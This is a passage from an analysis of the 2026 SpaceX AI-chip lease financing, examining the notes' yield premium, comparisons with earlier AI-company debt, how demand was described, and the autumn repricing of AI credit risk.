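The lower figure in the second row is the increase in the spread on SpaceX's 2056 bonds, and the higher one is the increase in the cost of five-year default insurance. The last row covers all the differences between the notes and SpaceX's ordinary bonds, plus any further loss of confidence between 7 October and 19 November. There probably was some further loss, since the cost of default insurance reached a new record on 5 November.

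"AI fears" may explain only part of the premium. Doubts about the resale value of chips are fears about AI, but even investors who were optimistic about AI would charge more for an unfamiliar contract, a very large sale or debt that is hard to resell.

### The premium in dollars

Two extra percentage points of interest would cost SpaceX about $800 million in the first full year of the lease, when the balance starts at $43.6 billion and averages about $40 billion. The extra cost then shrinks as SpaceX repays principal. Over the whole lease, it would total about $2.2 billion, compared with total interest of about $9 billion.

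Faisal instead compares the 8.28% lease rate with the 5.86% average coupon on SpaceX's June bonds. The 2.4-point difference would cost about $2.6 billion over the lease. However, the average June bond lasts almost 12 years, and Treasury yields have risen since June. These two problems happen to cancel out, so the result is close to the like-for-like premium on the A3 notes.

A more useful benchmark is the rate SpaceX would have paid to borrow unsecured for five years in November. A Treasury yield of 4.77%, plus the June spread and its increase up to 7 October, gives 6.4% to 6.7%. On that estimate, leasing costs SpaceX $1.8 billion to $2 billion more in interest than issuing its own bonds would have. This probably overstates the difference, because SpaceX could not have sold another $43.6 billion of unsecured bonds without pushing up their yields.

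The repayment schedule also affects how much of a burden the debt is. If SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion at 8.26% and repaid it in full in 60 equal monthly payments, it would owe about $816 million a month, for a total of $49 billion, including $9 billion of interest. A $43.6 billion loan on the same terms would cost $2.7 billion a quarter. Under the signed lease, rent on the full fleet starts about 20% higher, at $3.2 billion a quarter, and falls to about $2.3 billion by the end. Faster repayment keeps total interest down but takes more cash from SpaceX in the early years, when its spending on AI is expected to be heaviest.

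If the lessor drew all the money at once, the interest it paid while waiting for the chips would add to the cost. Interest on $43.6 billion at 8.28% is about $300 million a month. If the lessor earned about 4% on the unspent money, the net cost would be roughly $150 million a month.

SpaceX can afford these amounts. An extra $800 million a year is about 7% of its annualized third-quarter operating profit. Repaying the principal is a much greater burden, at more than $9 billion a year.

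### Compared with SpaceX's older debt

SpaceX and the companies it absorbed have borrowed at very different rates:

| Debt | Rate | Main support for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's debt from 2025, due 2030 | 12.5% fixed | xAI |
| X's debt, due 2029 | 9.5% fixed | X |
| Valor hardware leases, second quarter of 2026 | About 9.8% | SpaceX's rent and the hardware |
| Bank bridge loan, March 2026 | 4.58% | SpaceX and its planned share sale |
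| Five-year June bonds | 5.35% | SpaceX |
| A3 chip notes, November 2026 | 8.26% | SpaceX's rent and the chips |

The rates for xAI and X come from *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan*, an article by the credit research firm Octus. xAI also had loans at 7.25 percentage points above the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), a benchmark for overnight loans backed by Treasuries. That is about twice the spread on the A3 notes. The difference shows how valuable SpaceX's support is to the AI business. xAI borrowed as a startup with heavy losses, while the lessor has a claim on a company that also has Starlink's income and a large cash reserve.

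The Valor leases look like the closest comparison because they also financed AI hardware for SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that those leases cost about 9.8%, which is about 1.5 percentage points more than the new lease.

But the Valor rate has to cover more than the cost of debt, since Valor's investors put up 35% of the cost of the chips in the February deal. If the debt cost 8% and the lease returned 9.8% on the whole amount, the investors would earn about 13% on their share, before any gain from the chips' resale value. A lease rate of 9.8% is therefore consistent with debt that cost no more than the chip notes. In the new deal, SpaceX itself puts up the 15% that the notes don't cover, so the lease doesn't have to provide a high return to outside shareholders. The lower rate is good for SpaceX, but it is weak evidence that lenders have become more comfortable with its chips.

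SpaceX's bank loan was far cheaper than the chip debt. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* puts the rate on the $20 billion bridge loan at 4.58% on 31 March, lower than on any of the June bonds. The banks had reasons to lend cheaply that buyers of five-year chip notes did not. They expected SpaceX to repay them within months, out of a share sale or a bond issue, and some were competing to run that share sale. The bridge loan's rate is therefore weak evidence of what banks would have charged for the $10 billion that SpaceX first wanted to borrow from them for chips.

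### Why investment-grade notes yielded more than 8%

The average American investment-grade bond yielded about 5.95% on the day of the sale, 2.3 percentage points less than the A3 notes. If the A3 notes are rated single-A, which is plausible but unconfirmed, the gap with similarly rated debt is larger.

Investors had reasons to worry that SpaceX might default. S&P expects the company's cash burn to rise sharply in 2027 and again in 2028, according to Advisor Perspectives. The notes will be outstanding in both years. If the rent starts in the second quarter of 2027, SpaceX will still owe more than 60% of the principal at the end of 2028.

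But the price of default insurance puts a rough limit on how much of the spread this can explain. Under the hell-or-high-water clause, noteholders should lose money only if SpaceX itself fails. Five-year insurance against a SpaceX default cost 1.94 points a year in October, which already included some payment for uncertainty. The spread was about 1.5 points higher than that on the A3 notes and about 1 point higher on the A2 notes. The cost of insurance had risen by November, so the true differences were probably somewhat smaller.

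Doubts about the value of used chips do not seem to explain the whole 3.5-point spread. Faisal notes that KBRA has flagged uncertainty about what the chips would fetch in a forced sale. But the October insurance fee implied at most about a 3.2% chance of default a year. Even if noteholders recovered only 73% of their principal from the chips, as they would after two years of 40% annual falls in value, the expected loss would be less than 0.9 points a year. For expected losses to explain the whole spread, the chips would have to be nearly worthless, the claim on SpaceX would have to recover almost nothing, and default would have to be more likely than the insurance market implied.

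Investors want to be paid for uncertainty as well as for the loss they expect, and nobody has had to sell a fleet of chips this size after a default. An insurer could think the chips would probably cover the debt and still want an extra percentage point of yield in case that estimate was badly wrong. Chip value therefore probably affects the yield mainly through uncertainty about what the chips would sell for.

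The A2 and A3 notes depend on the same company, lease and chips, but the A2 tranche is smaller and probably safer. It still paid 2.9 points over Treasuries, nearly three times the spread on SpaceX's unsecured five-year bonds. The A3 notes' weaker position can therefore explain only the extra 0.6 points or so in their spread.

Novelty is a more likely explanation for the part that both tranches share. 财联社 reports that buyers of investment-grade bonds were still unfamiliar with GPU financing and found the structure hard to assess. A fund that normally buys unsecured company bonds has to study the lease, the vehicle, the collateral and the order of repayment before it can buy these notes. Many funds won't do that work unless the notes offer a wider spread than an ordinary bond.

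SpaceX also had to win back investors who had lost money on its June bonds. Davis Hebert of CreditSights, a credit research firm, said that some clients doubted the new deal because of those losses and that the wide spread was meant to attract traditional investors. Hebert's account is useful because he was hearing from potential buyers, but it can't show how much of the premium was due to the earlier losses.

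The financing's size made the problem harder. The A3 tranche alone was slightly larger than the whole June bond sale. To sell that much of one security, the sellers had to offer every buyer the yield needed to attract the last few billion dollars of demand. More chip debt is probably coming. Scott Goodwin, a co-founder of the investment firm Diameter Capital Partners, estimates that companies will need about $1.5 trillion to buy AI chips, enough for more than 30 financings of this size. Investors who expect so many similar deals have little reason to accept a low yield on this one.

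In early December, CoreWeave borrowed $4.3 billion against GPUs at 3.00 points above SOFR, according to Second Order by TKN. SpaceX's A3 spread was about half a point higher for nearly six times as much debt. The comparison is rough because CoreWeave's rate floats and SpaceX's is fixed, but it suggests that SpaceX would have paid most of that spread even if it had borrowed much less.

It is harder to judge how much extra yield investors wanted because the notes are difficult to resell. Private investment-grade debt usually pays more than similar public bonds, but 1.5 points would be a lot for that reason alone. The large investors who committed early may have planned to hold the notes until SpaceX repaid them, in which case they would have cared little about reselling. The notes also return cash every quarter, which reduces the need to sell.

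The sellers' priorities probably also kept the yield high. In June they cut the 10-year spread by a quarter of a point as orders came in, but in November they increased the size of the sale and left the yields within 0.1 points of the October guidance. If investors would have accepted a lower yield on the original $40.2 billion, part of the 8.26% was the cost of borrowing about $3.4 billion more and closing the deal before the end of the year.

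SpaceX had reason to accept that trade. If AI infrastructure pays for itself even half as quickly as its finance chief claims, getting the chips a few months sooner is worth far more than a lower interest rate. Leasing also preserved SpaceX's capacity to sell ordinary bonds later, which is valuable because the company plans several more years of heavy borrowing.

SpaceX's own credit risk most likely accounts for around 2 of the 3.5 points. The rest probably mostly compensates investors for buying a huge amount of an unfamiliar kind of debt whose collateral is hard to value. This split is uncertain because there is no published price for SpaceX's five-year credit on the day of the sale. If default insurance cost 2.5 points that day, for example, only about 1 point would be left for the structure, size and chips.

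## How much investors wanted to buy

According to Reuters, Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced on 20 November that investors had ordered more of the chip notes than were on offer, and that the two firms had enlarged the sale because of strong demand. They gave no order total, and outsiders can't tell how far orders exceeded the amount for sale, which tranches investors preferred, or who ended up with most of the notes.

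The debt grew by 8%, from the $40.2 billion proposed two days earlier to about $43.6 billion. This increase is better evidence of demand than the word "oversubscribed", because someone had to commit the extra money. By comparison, SpaceX enlarged its bond sale in June by 25%.

### How the sale was built

A very large debt sale usually begins well before the official offering, and the chip financing seems to have followed the normal order:

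1. The arrangers, the firms that design and sell the debt, privately approach a few very large investors. In early October SpaceX was talking to banks and asset managers, according to Milwaukee Sun's *SpaceX in talks to raise $40 billion for Nvidia AI chips*, and Pimco was considering a piece.
2. Some of these investors become anchors, which means they commit early to buying a large amount, often in return for influence over the terms or a guaranteed share. The anchors for the chip notes were BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and accounts advised by KKR. The sellers didn't name Pimco, though it may still have bought some notes.
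3. The arrangers may underwrite the deal, promising the borrower its money whether or not they find enough buyers. SpaceX disclosed a binding commitment from the Apollo-managed entity on 26 October.
4. The arrangers offer the rest of the debt to more investors, a stage called syndication, and collect orders.
5. They adjust the yield and the size until orders cover the amount for sale, then decide how much each buyer gets.

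The October commitment did not fix the interest rate. As far as the published terms show, SpaceX would have paid a higher rent if investors had demanded a higher yield. The main risk for Apollo and Goldman was therefore that they would not find enough buyers at any rate SpaceX would accept.

Musk described the debt as mostly callable, meaning SpaceX can repay it early (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*). Investors usually dislike that option because borrowers use it when interest rates fall. The make-whole payment in the signed lease removes most of the disadvantage, so the option probably did little to reduce demand.

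On 22 October, DiMauro and Hoffman reported that the safer piece of the debt would probably price the following week. The A2 notes, probably that piece, priced on 19 November, about three weeks late. Slow orders could explain the delay, but so could unfinished lease documents or the market sell-off of 5 November. A serious shortage of buyers is unlikely, because arrangers who are short of orders normally have to raise the yield, and the final yield was slightly below the October guidance.

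### The November marketing

On 4 November, a media report said Goldman and Apollo were in talks to sell portions of the financing. They had asked some institutions to take stakes of up to $500 million before syndication, according to Ehsan. In the Greek article *Goldman και Apollo ψάχνουν επενδυτές για το mega deal των $40 δισ*, Νιάκα (2026) wrote that they were seeking investors amid political upheaval and doubts about the returns on AI investment.

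This was probably the stage between finding anchor investors and opening the sale to everyone else. Ehsan notes that banks routinely sell pieces of a large loan in this way. The sale could look like an attempt to get rid of unwanted debt because Musk had said ten days earlier that the deal was closed. Nobody had independently verified the report, and Goldman declined to comment, but later accounts of the sale fit it well.

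By 19 November, the sellers had placed about $26 billion of the $32 billion of notes due to price that day, leaving about $6 billion open to new orders. These figures come from people familiar with the sale, cited in *SpaceX周四拟进行至少320亿美元AI芯片相关债务融资*, a news brief from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. InternetUA gives a lower figure of more than $19 billion in early commitments, which may be from an earlier date. The anchors probably took much more than $500 million each.

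The extra $3.4 billion may not have come from bond investors. In Ehsan's account of the plan on 4 November, a $7 billion prepayment by SpaceX and an $8.3 billion bank loan would cover part of the $47.3 billion equipment cost. That left $32 billion for bonds, almost exactly the amount that priced on 19 November. Unless the press missed a late increase, the bond sale didn't grow, and the additional money came from a larger bank loan or from notes sold separately.

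The extra $3.4 billion could plausibly have come from the bank loan, judging by an earlier Apollo chip financing with Broadcom. Apollo listed Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Citi and UBS as joint lead arrangers of that deal's "A1" tranche, a title banks normally use for loans. The two SpaceX tranches with published yields are A2 and A3, so A1 may be SpaceX's bank loan. If banks did supply the extra money, the increase is evidence that they wanted the safest part of the debt, but it provides little evidence about demand for the rest.

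### What "oversubscribed" can mean

An oversubscription figure depends on which notes the sellers count. Suppose investors submitted $12 billion of orders for the $6 billion of notes still open on 19 November. The sellers could say orders were twice the amount available. But if they also counted the $26 billion already placed, orders would be $38 billion for $32 billion of notes, or about 1.2 times.

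Measured demand also depends on when the orders are counted. 杨 reports in *SpaceX收涨1%，终结三连跌！首发债券获约3.6倍认购，凸显市场心态谨慎* that orders for the June bonds were about 3.6 times the amount sold. That was the peak, and by the time the sellers set the price, investors had withdrawn enough orders to lower the ratio to 2.9.

Investors also order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. A fund that wants $100 million of notes and expects to get a third of its order will ask for $300 million. If every fund does this, $6 billion of real demand produces $18 billion of orders. A fund that then receives more than it expected may sell the excess as soon as trading begins.

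Even a perfectly honest set of orders measures demand only at the yield on offer. The following figures are invented, but they show how strong demand and a high yield can go together in a $44 billion sale:

| Yield on offer | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7.50% | $25 billion | $19 billion short |
| 8.00% | $38 billion | $6 billion short |
| 8.26% | $48 billion | Oversubscribed, at 1.1 times the amount |
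| 8.75% | $70 billion | Oversubscribed, at 1.6 times the amount |

In this example, the sellers could truthfully announce an oversubscribed deal at 8.26%, although the same investors wouldn't have funded it at 8%. The order total also doesn't show how risky investors thought SpaceX was. At 8.26%, an investor who thought it fairly risky might order because the yield was just high enough, while one who thought it safe might order because the deal was a bargain.

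### Who described the demand

Most of the people who described the demand had something to gain from making the financing look successful:

| Claim | Who made it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| The financing had "closed" (25 October) | Musk | Showing shareholders and suppliers that SpaceX could pay for its chips |
| The notes were oversubscribed and the sale enlarged (20 November) | Apollo and Goldman | Winning more business of this kind |
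| About $26 billion was already placed (19 November) | Unnamed people familiar with the sale | Unknown, but people involved in a sale benefit if it looks nearly complete |
| Some investors doubted the deal after losing money on the June bonds | Davis Hebert of CreditSights | Sells research to investors and had no reported role in the sale |

Apollo had reason to advertise a success. In July, *Apollo Muscles In on Wall Street’s Turf With $300 Billion of Loans* (Benitez, 2026) reported that Apollo now competes with banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman to arrange loans for large, established companies. Sing Tao Daily reported that the SpaceX deal might become a template for later financings, so a reputation for strong demand could help Apollo sell those too.

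The sellers' statement is still probably true, because a false claim in a formal public announcement would carry legal risk and damage their standing with investors they need for future deals. Other outlets have repeated the claim, but this adds little support. ServerNews' *Apollo и Goldman Sachs возглавили сделку по финансированию закупки ускорителей* (2026), for example, relays a trade-press article about the same announcement.

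The anchor investors' commitments are stronger evidence of demand than the sellers' description, because BlackRock and KKR had to decide that the notes were worth buying. ServerNews reports that KKR's portion came from funds and accounts over which it has discretion, so KKR chose the investment but its clients bear most of the risk. Goldman Sachs Asset Management also invests mainly for clients and has a duty to act in their interest, but its order is a less independent endorsement because its parent bank was selling the notes.

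BlackRock, Goldman and KKR are also partners in Nvidia's $500 billion financing effort. They would benefit if chip-backed debt became an ordinary investment, and might accept slightly worse terms to help establish the market. That motive can't explain much of their demand, since they would lose clients if they knowingly bought bad debt, but it makes them less typical of investors.

### What Apollo and Goldman kept

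Neither firm has disclosed how much of the debt it kept, and no figure has been published for Athene, Apollo's insurer. Apollo probably kept some. Its partner Jamshid Ehsani credited the deal to the firm's ability to combine origination, structuring, distribution and principal investing, according to *阿波罗与高盛完成440亿美元SpaceX GPU融资定价* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Principal investing means investing money that Apollo itself controls rather than finding other buyers. Apollo manages about $1.07 trillion, so it could have kept $10 billion of the notes using about 1% of its assets.

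Apollo manages the leasing entity but may have little money at risk. Second Order by TKN describes lease terms under which SpaceX's 15% payment and the notes cover the full price of the chips. The entity's owners therefore don't need to contribute money that would take losses before the noteholders, unlike Valor's investors in the February deal.

That earlier deal also shows that the firm that first provides the money may not hold the debt for long. Apollo provided the $3.5 billion, but the public description of the notes comes from a fund document by State Street, another asset manager. This suggests Apollo passed some of them on.

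US rules may have required the sellers to keep some of the credit risk. EconoTimes described the proposed financing as asset-backed securities, which are debts repaid from a particular pool of assets. The sponsor of such securities generally has to retain at least 5% of the credit risk. If the rule applies without an exemption, 5% of $43.6 billion would be about $2.2 billion, although the exact amount depends on the form the retained stake takes.

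If Apollo kept a large share of the notes, that alone would not show whether outside demand was weak. Apollo may have wanted billions of dollars of the notes for Athene, or it may have been left with notes that nobody else would buy at 8.26%. Knowing how much it had planned to keep would help distinguish these explanations. If Athene bought a large part, fewer outside investors had to accept the price, so the yield would be a weaker measure of what the wider market wanted.

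### Better evidence of demand

The most useful missing figure is how many orders would have remained if the sellers had cut the yields substantially in November. Orders fell by $16 billion as the sellers cut the spreads in June, but the November yields barely moved from the October guidance.

Trading after a sale also helps show whether orders reflected lasting demand, because investors who padded their orders tend to sell quickly. The spread on SpaceX's 2056 bonds widened by 0.28 percentage points within days of the June sale, while spreads on Nvidia's long-dated bonds from a sale of the same size that month widened by only about 0.08, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)巨额新债承压 利差走阔账面浮亏超3亿美元* (2026). Spreads on the long-dated bonds that Alphabet, Google's parent, sold in February had narrowed. Huge bond sales by technology companies therefore don't always lead to sharp widening, so the large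 June order total looks like a poor guide to lasting demand for SpaceX's debt.

No published report gives a trading price for the chip notes since 20 November. The early buyers may not plan to sell, so the lack of prices doesn't by itself indicate trouble. If prices do appear, even bad news could lower them only slightly, because the principal is due back in about three years on average. A quarter-point rise in yield would lower the price of a $100 note by only about 65 cents.

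Some of the buyers should become known in 2027. American insurers list the bonds they own in annual statements due on 1 March, and many investment funds publish their holdings more often. These filings could show how much of the debt Athene's American companies bought, and whether investors other than the firms that helped launch the sale own any of the notes.

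## Whether investors repriced SpaceX or all AI borrowers

Investors came to see the debt of many AI borrowers, including SpaceX, as riskier in autumn 2026. The cost of insuring SpaceX's debt against default roughly doubled between June and October, but so did the cost for Nvidia, a much stronger company with little need to borrow. At least half of the rise for SpaceX therefore seems to come from a general repricing of AI debt.

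### The autumn repricing

On 8 October, two days after news of the chip financing broke, Bloomberg reported record prices for default insurance on several AI companies. *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债* (董, 2026) cites Bloomberg's five-year figures of 261 basis points for Oracle, 197 for SpaceX and 136 for Broadcom. Oracle is a software and cloud company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres.

The investors whom 董 quotes gave different reasons. Steven Kohlenstein of T. Rowe Price said that risk was concentrating in a small group of companies that depend on the same AI investment cycle. Andrew Dassori of Wavelength Capital Management expected competition and possible regulation to slow these companies' revenue growth. Mark Clegg, a trader at Allspring Global Investments, was more concerned about the amount of borrowing, because each new deal competes for the same investors' money.

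The price of insurance against default kept rising. On 15 October, Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) put the price for Oracle's debt at 288 basis points and for CoreWeave's above 1,000. Prices for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia were also at record highs, though far lower. By 20 October, the price had reached 322 basis points for Oracle and 226 for SpaceX, according to Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

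The table shows each company's broad S&P rating category at the start of 2026, or in June for SpaceX. Published figures don't go back to June for every company.

| Borrower | Rating | Five-year default insurance, basis points | Recent borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | BBB | 110 in June, 226 by 20 October | $43.6 billion for chips at about 8.28%, November |
| Oracle | BBB | About 204 in early September, 322 on 19 October | $25 billion of bonds in 2026; in talks over a chip lease in October |
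| Nvidia | AA | 45 in early July, 101 in October | $25 billion of bonds, June |
| Meta | AA | 108 in October, a record | $25 billion of bonds in 2026 |
| Amazon | AA | A record in mid-October | $25 billion of bonds in July, with up to 0.21 points of extra yield |
| Alphabet | AA | A record in mid-October | Bonds sold at a large concession, August |
| CoreWeave | Junk | About 1,090 by 20 October | $4.3 billion against chips at 3.00 points over SOFR, December |

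CoreWeave was in by far the most trouble. The yield on one of its five-year bonds rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, and default insurance prices implied a chance of more than 60% that it would fail to service its debts within five years, according to an Economist article quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). 观察者网's *AI还在疯狂烧钱，华尔街开始担心：这些科技公司还得起债吗？* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's net interest cost reached $640 million in the second quarter, a quarter of its revenue, and that the company lost $626 million. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied in a memo that the market sometimes misjudges companies and that CoreWeave had enough contracted orders to support its debts. The backlog was about $104 billion, roughly twice what it owed.

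### Three possible causes

Investors could have been worried about the returns on AI, the amount of new debt, or SpaceX itself. These worries would affect prices differently.

| Cause | What should happen if it dominates |
|---|---|
| Worry about AI returns | Default insurance rises across the sector, even for companies that borrow little, and rises most where AI income has to repay the debt |
| Too much new debt | Orders shrink and yields rise even for very safe borrowers, then spreads narrow when sales pause |
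| Doubts about SpaceX | SpaceX's debt reacts to its own news and weakens more than the debt of similar companies |

### The amount of new debt

Amazon's bond sale in July is good evidence that supply mattered, because Amazon's ability to repay can't have changed much since March. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds with orders at 2.5 times that amount, down from 3.2 times in March, and paid 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on the longest-dated debt. Its orders were also lower than the 2.9 times SpaceX had in June when it priced its own bonds, so a modest order book didn't indicate a problem specific to SpaceX.

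Investors were already sensitive to price in 2025. When Amazon sold $15 billion of notes that November, they withdrew 40% of their orders because the final yield was too low, a Bloomberg (2025) column reported. SpaceX lost 18% of its peak orders in June 2026.

Demand weakened mainly for bonds from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Ma cites Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, who found that orders for these bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on sale in February to less than twice in July. For investment-grade bonds in general, the ratio fell by only about 0.5. Apollo earns more when AI borrowers have to offer better terms, but Slok's figures are consistent with what portfolio managers told Reuters in *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). They did not expect hyperscalers to default, but they wanted higher yields because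 the borrowing was so large and unpredictable. Some were also reconsidering how much they could hold of any one company.

The hyperscalers' accounts support that view. Their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly EBITDA has grown by $323 billion, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, is keeping cash in reserve because so much AI investment still needs financing and yields may rise further. If many buyers do the same, expected borrowing raises yields before companies issue the bonds.

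On 17 November, two days before the chip notes priced, Goldman Sachs's credit strategists raised their forecast of AI project finance in 2027 from $300 billion to $545 billion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛上调2027年AI项目融资预期逾八成至5450亿美元 并提示融资成本走高* (2026). Of this, $225 billion would pay for data-centre buildings and $320 billion for chips. The chip portion alone is several times the size of SpaceX's financing. Goldman had separately forecast $420 billion of hyperscaler bonds, which brings the total to nearly $1 trillion.

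Goldman was selling the SpaceX notes at the time, but forecasting so much competing debt was unlikely to help it sell them. The forecast is also uncertain because some chip financings need a guarantee from the chipmaker, and Nvidia has said it will assess future guarantees strictly.

The supply of new bonds can't fully explain the weakness in AI credit, because AI credit weakened during a pause in bond sales. Hyperscalers sold no investment-grade dollar bonds in September, according to 张, citing a column by Bloomberg's Shuli Ren. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman, had expected lighter supply late in the year to narrow AI spreads for a month or two (卜, 2026, in *高盛警告：AI债务市场进入“风暴眼”，短暂喘息之后将迎来更大冲击*). Instead, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose by 40 basis points between early September and 7 October, and by another 78 in the next twelve days.

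If investors react to debt they expect as well as debt already on sale, the supply explanation works for October but less well for September. SpaceX, Broadcom and Oracle were together seeking more than $150 billion within a week in early October, by 董's count.

AI borrowing may also have raised the Treasury yields that SpaceX's rates are based on. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors economies in East and Southeast Asia, studied 14 hyperscaler bond issues between January 2023 and October 2026. On the day a company announced one, 10-year Treasury yields rose an average of 3.8 basis points more than usual, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). About 2.5 of those points came from a rise in the extra return investors want for holding long-dated debt. The effect of one sale is small, and the study does not show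 how long it lasts. Still, AI borrowing may have caused some of the rise in Treasury yields since June, and subtracting Treasury yields from SpaceX's yields would hide that effect.

### Doubts about the returns on AI

Nvidia is the best test of whether investors had become worried about AI itself. It expected to spend only about $8 billion on capital investment in its current financial year and had $62.6 billion of cash before its June bond sale, according to Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale*. Investors therefore had no obvious reason to fear that it would issue too many new bonds. Yet the cost of insuring its debt more than doubled between early July and October, most likely because Nvidia would suffer if its customers stopped buying chips.

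The ranking of the companies also fits this explanation. The companies with the largest profits outside AI had the cheapest insurance, and CoreWeave, which has almost no other business, had the most expensive. SpaceX was in between, consistent with Hoffman's description of it as an "in-betweener."

Credit default swap prices probably exaggerate how much investors' expectations of default rose. Weekly trading in swaps on seven large technology companies averaged more than $9 billion in September, up from less than $2 billion in July, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited by Hedgeweek. Some buyers were share investors who were hedging against an AI slump and found swaps cheaper than options that pay out when share prices fall.

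A pure supply problem would also have been more likely to affect other corporate borrowers. In November 2025, Morgan Stanley argued that technology borrowing could widen spreads across the whole corporate market, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech's AI Debt Wave Threatening to Swamp Credit Markets* (2025). A year later, the average investment-grade spread was still below 80 basis points. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that investors had cash and increasingly preferred to lend it outside the AI boom. Buyers were avoiding AI borrowers, either because they already owned too much of that debt or because they doubted the companies' plans.

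### Doubts about SpaceX itself

Some of investors' doubts applied mainly to SpaceX, and these were clearest in the summer. SpaceX's June bonds weakened within days, while Nvidia's new bonds barely moved. In July, Connect CRE attributed the weakness to valuation, leverage and execution risk, and contrasted SpaceX with AI companies that could service their debt from large operating cash flows. SpaceX had lost $4.28 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $4.69 billion.

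Some of those doubts lasted into October. 张 reports that Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst, told 40 clients about SpaceX, and none said they owned its shares. Some doubted that it could become an important supplier of advanced AI models. Some potential lenders approached about the chip financing said they had initially received only a two-page memo with pictures of space, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 许 in *CDS集体狂飙、“SpaceX们”仍在疯狂借钱*.

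But by October the cost of insuring SpaceX's debt against default was rising with the rest of the sector's. It had been about 150 basis points in mid-September, so nearly two thirds of the rise since June came in the following five weeks, when the cost for other AI companies was also rising quickly. Between 7 and 20 October, after investors knew about the $40 billion request, the cost rose by 16% for SpaceX, about 25% for Nvidia and 32% for Oracle. If the request had been the main cause, SpaceX's cost should have risen the most.

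Over the whole period, insurance costs rose by 105% (116 basis points) for SpaceX and 124% (56 basis points) for Nvidia. Subtracting Nvidia's rise in basis points would leave about half of SpaceX's rise to be explained by its own problems, while subtracting the same percentage rise as Nvidia's would leave nothing. The percentage comparison is probably more accurate, because spreads on riskier companies usually widen by more basis points when investors become more worried about an industry.

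Nvidia is an imperfect measure of the sector because its price reflects worries about the customers it finances, and SpaceX is one of its customers. SpaceX also added to the sector's trouble by seeking $40 billion while others were seeking far more. A reasonable estimate is therefore that between half and all of the repricing was shared across AI borrowers, with the upper end more likely after mid-September than before.

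Oracle's bonds fell after a problem specific to that company. In late September an event outside its control threatened to delay Jupiter, one of its large data-centre projects. Its 2056 bonds fell to a record low and yielded more than 8%, above the average for bonds rated B, a category well inside junk. SpaceX's 2056 bonds also yielded about 8% in early October, at a price of about 85 cents on the dollar, but roughly half of their fall since June came from higher Treasury yields.

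In October, Musk credited SpaceX's diversified business and investment-grade rating for the chip financing and predicted that some AI rivals would fail, according to MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but participants in the insurance market also considered SpaceX safer than CoreWeave and even Oracle, which had a similar rating.

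### The chip notes and earlier deals

None of these three causes fully explains the yield on the chip notes. The A3 notes paid about 3.5 percentage points over Treasuries, while insurance on SpaceX's debt cost 2.26 points by 20 October. The difference of about 1.2 points, which is smaller than it would be using insurance prices from early October, has to compensate investors for the structure, the chips and the size of the sale.

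Meta's data-centre financing of October 2025 is a useful comparison. Beignet, a special-purpose vehicle controlled by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl, sold about $27 billion of bonds to build a Louisiana campus that Meta would rent.

| | Meta's Beignet bonds | CoreWeave chip loan | SpaceX A3 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Amount | About $27 billion | $4.3 billion | About $25.2 billion |
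| Rating | A+ | Not published | Investment grade, exact grade unclear |
| Price | 6.58%, about 2.25 points over Treasuries | 3.00 points over SOFR | 8.26%, about 3.5 points over Treasuries |
| Security | A data centre and its lease | Chips | Chips and their lease |
| Recourse | Meta's rent, and its guarantee of part of the campus's value if it leaves | Not published; CoreWeave guarantees some of its chip loans | SpaceX's rent for the full term |

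Meta sold ordinary 40-year bonds the same month at about 1.1 points over Treasuries. The Beignet bonds therefore cost about 1.15 points more than Meta's own debt, almost the same as SpaceX's extra 1.2 points. Meta was one of the world's strongest borrowers, and investors had not yet repriced AI debt as much as they did in autumn 2026. This suggests a premium of about a point is normal for a huge financing through a new vehicle, whoever the tenant is.

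The match is partly luck. The Beignet bonds should need a larger premium because they last until 2049, but the shorter chip notes should need one because they depend on equipment that loses value quickly, not on a building. The Beignet bonds also rose sharply soon after their sale, so the sellers had probably offered more yield than they needed. By 8 October 2026 those gains had gone and the bonds were at a record low, according to 许, who describes them as a proxy for data-centre debt. Investors had become less willing to finance such vehicles even when Meta paid the rent.

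The rates on CoreWeave's chip loans have instead fallen. In July 2025 it paid 4.00 points over SOFR to borrow $2.6 billion for chips that would serve OpenAI. In December 2026 it paid 3.00 points over SOFR, two months after the cost of insuring its unsecured debt had passed 10 points. Lenders were apparently willing to rely on the chips, and probably on customers' contracts, even though they doubted the company. This is evidence that investors had not turned against chip-backed debt in general, though they did charge much more in some cases. Volta Infrastructure, a smaller AI cloud company, was offering about 11% on a $5 billion loan in early October, 张 reports, even though the loan repays principal gradually, like the SpaceX notes.

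### The share sell-off of 5 November

AI shares had their worst day of the autumn while the chip notes were being marketed. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web. That was a day after the first reports that Goldman and Apollo were offering pieces of the debt to other investors, and two weeks before the notes priced. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction.

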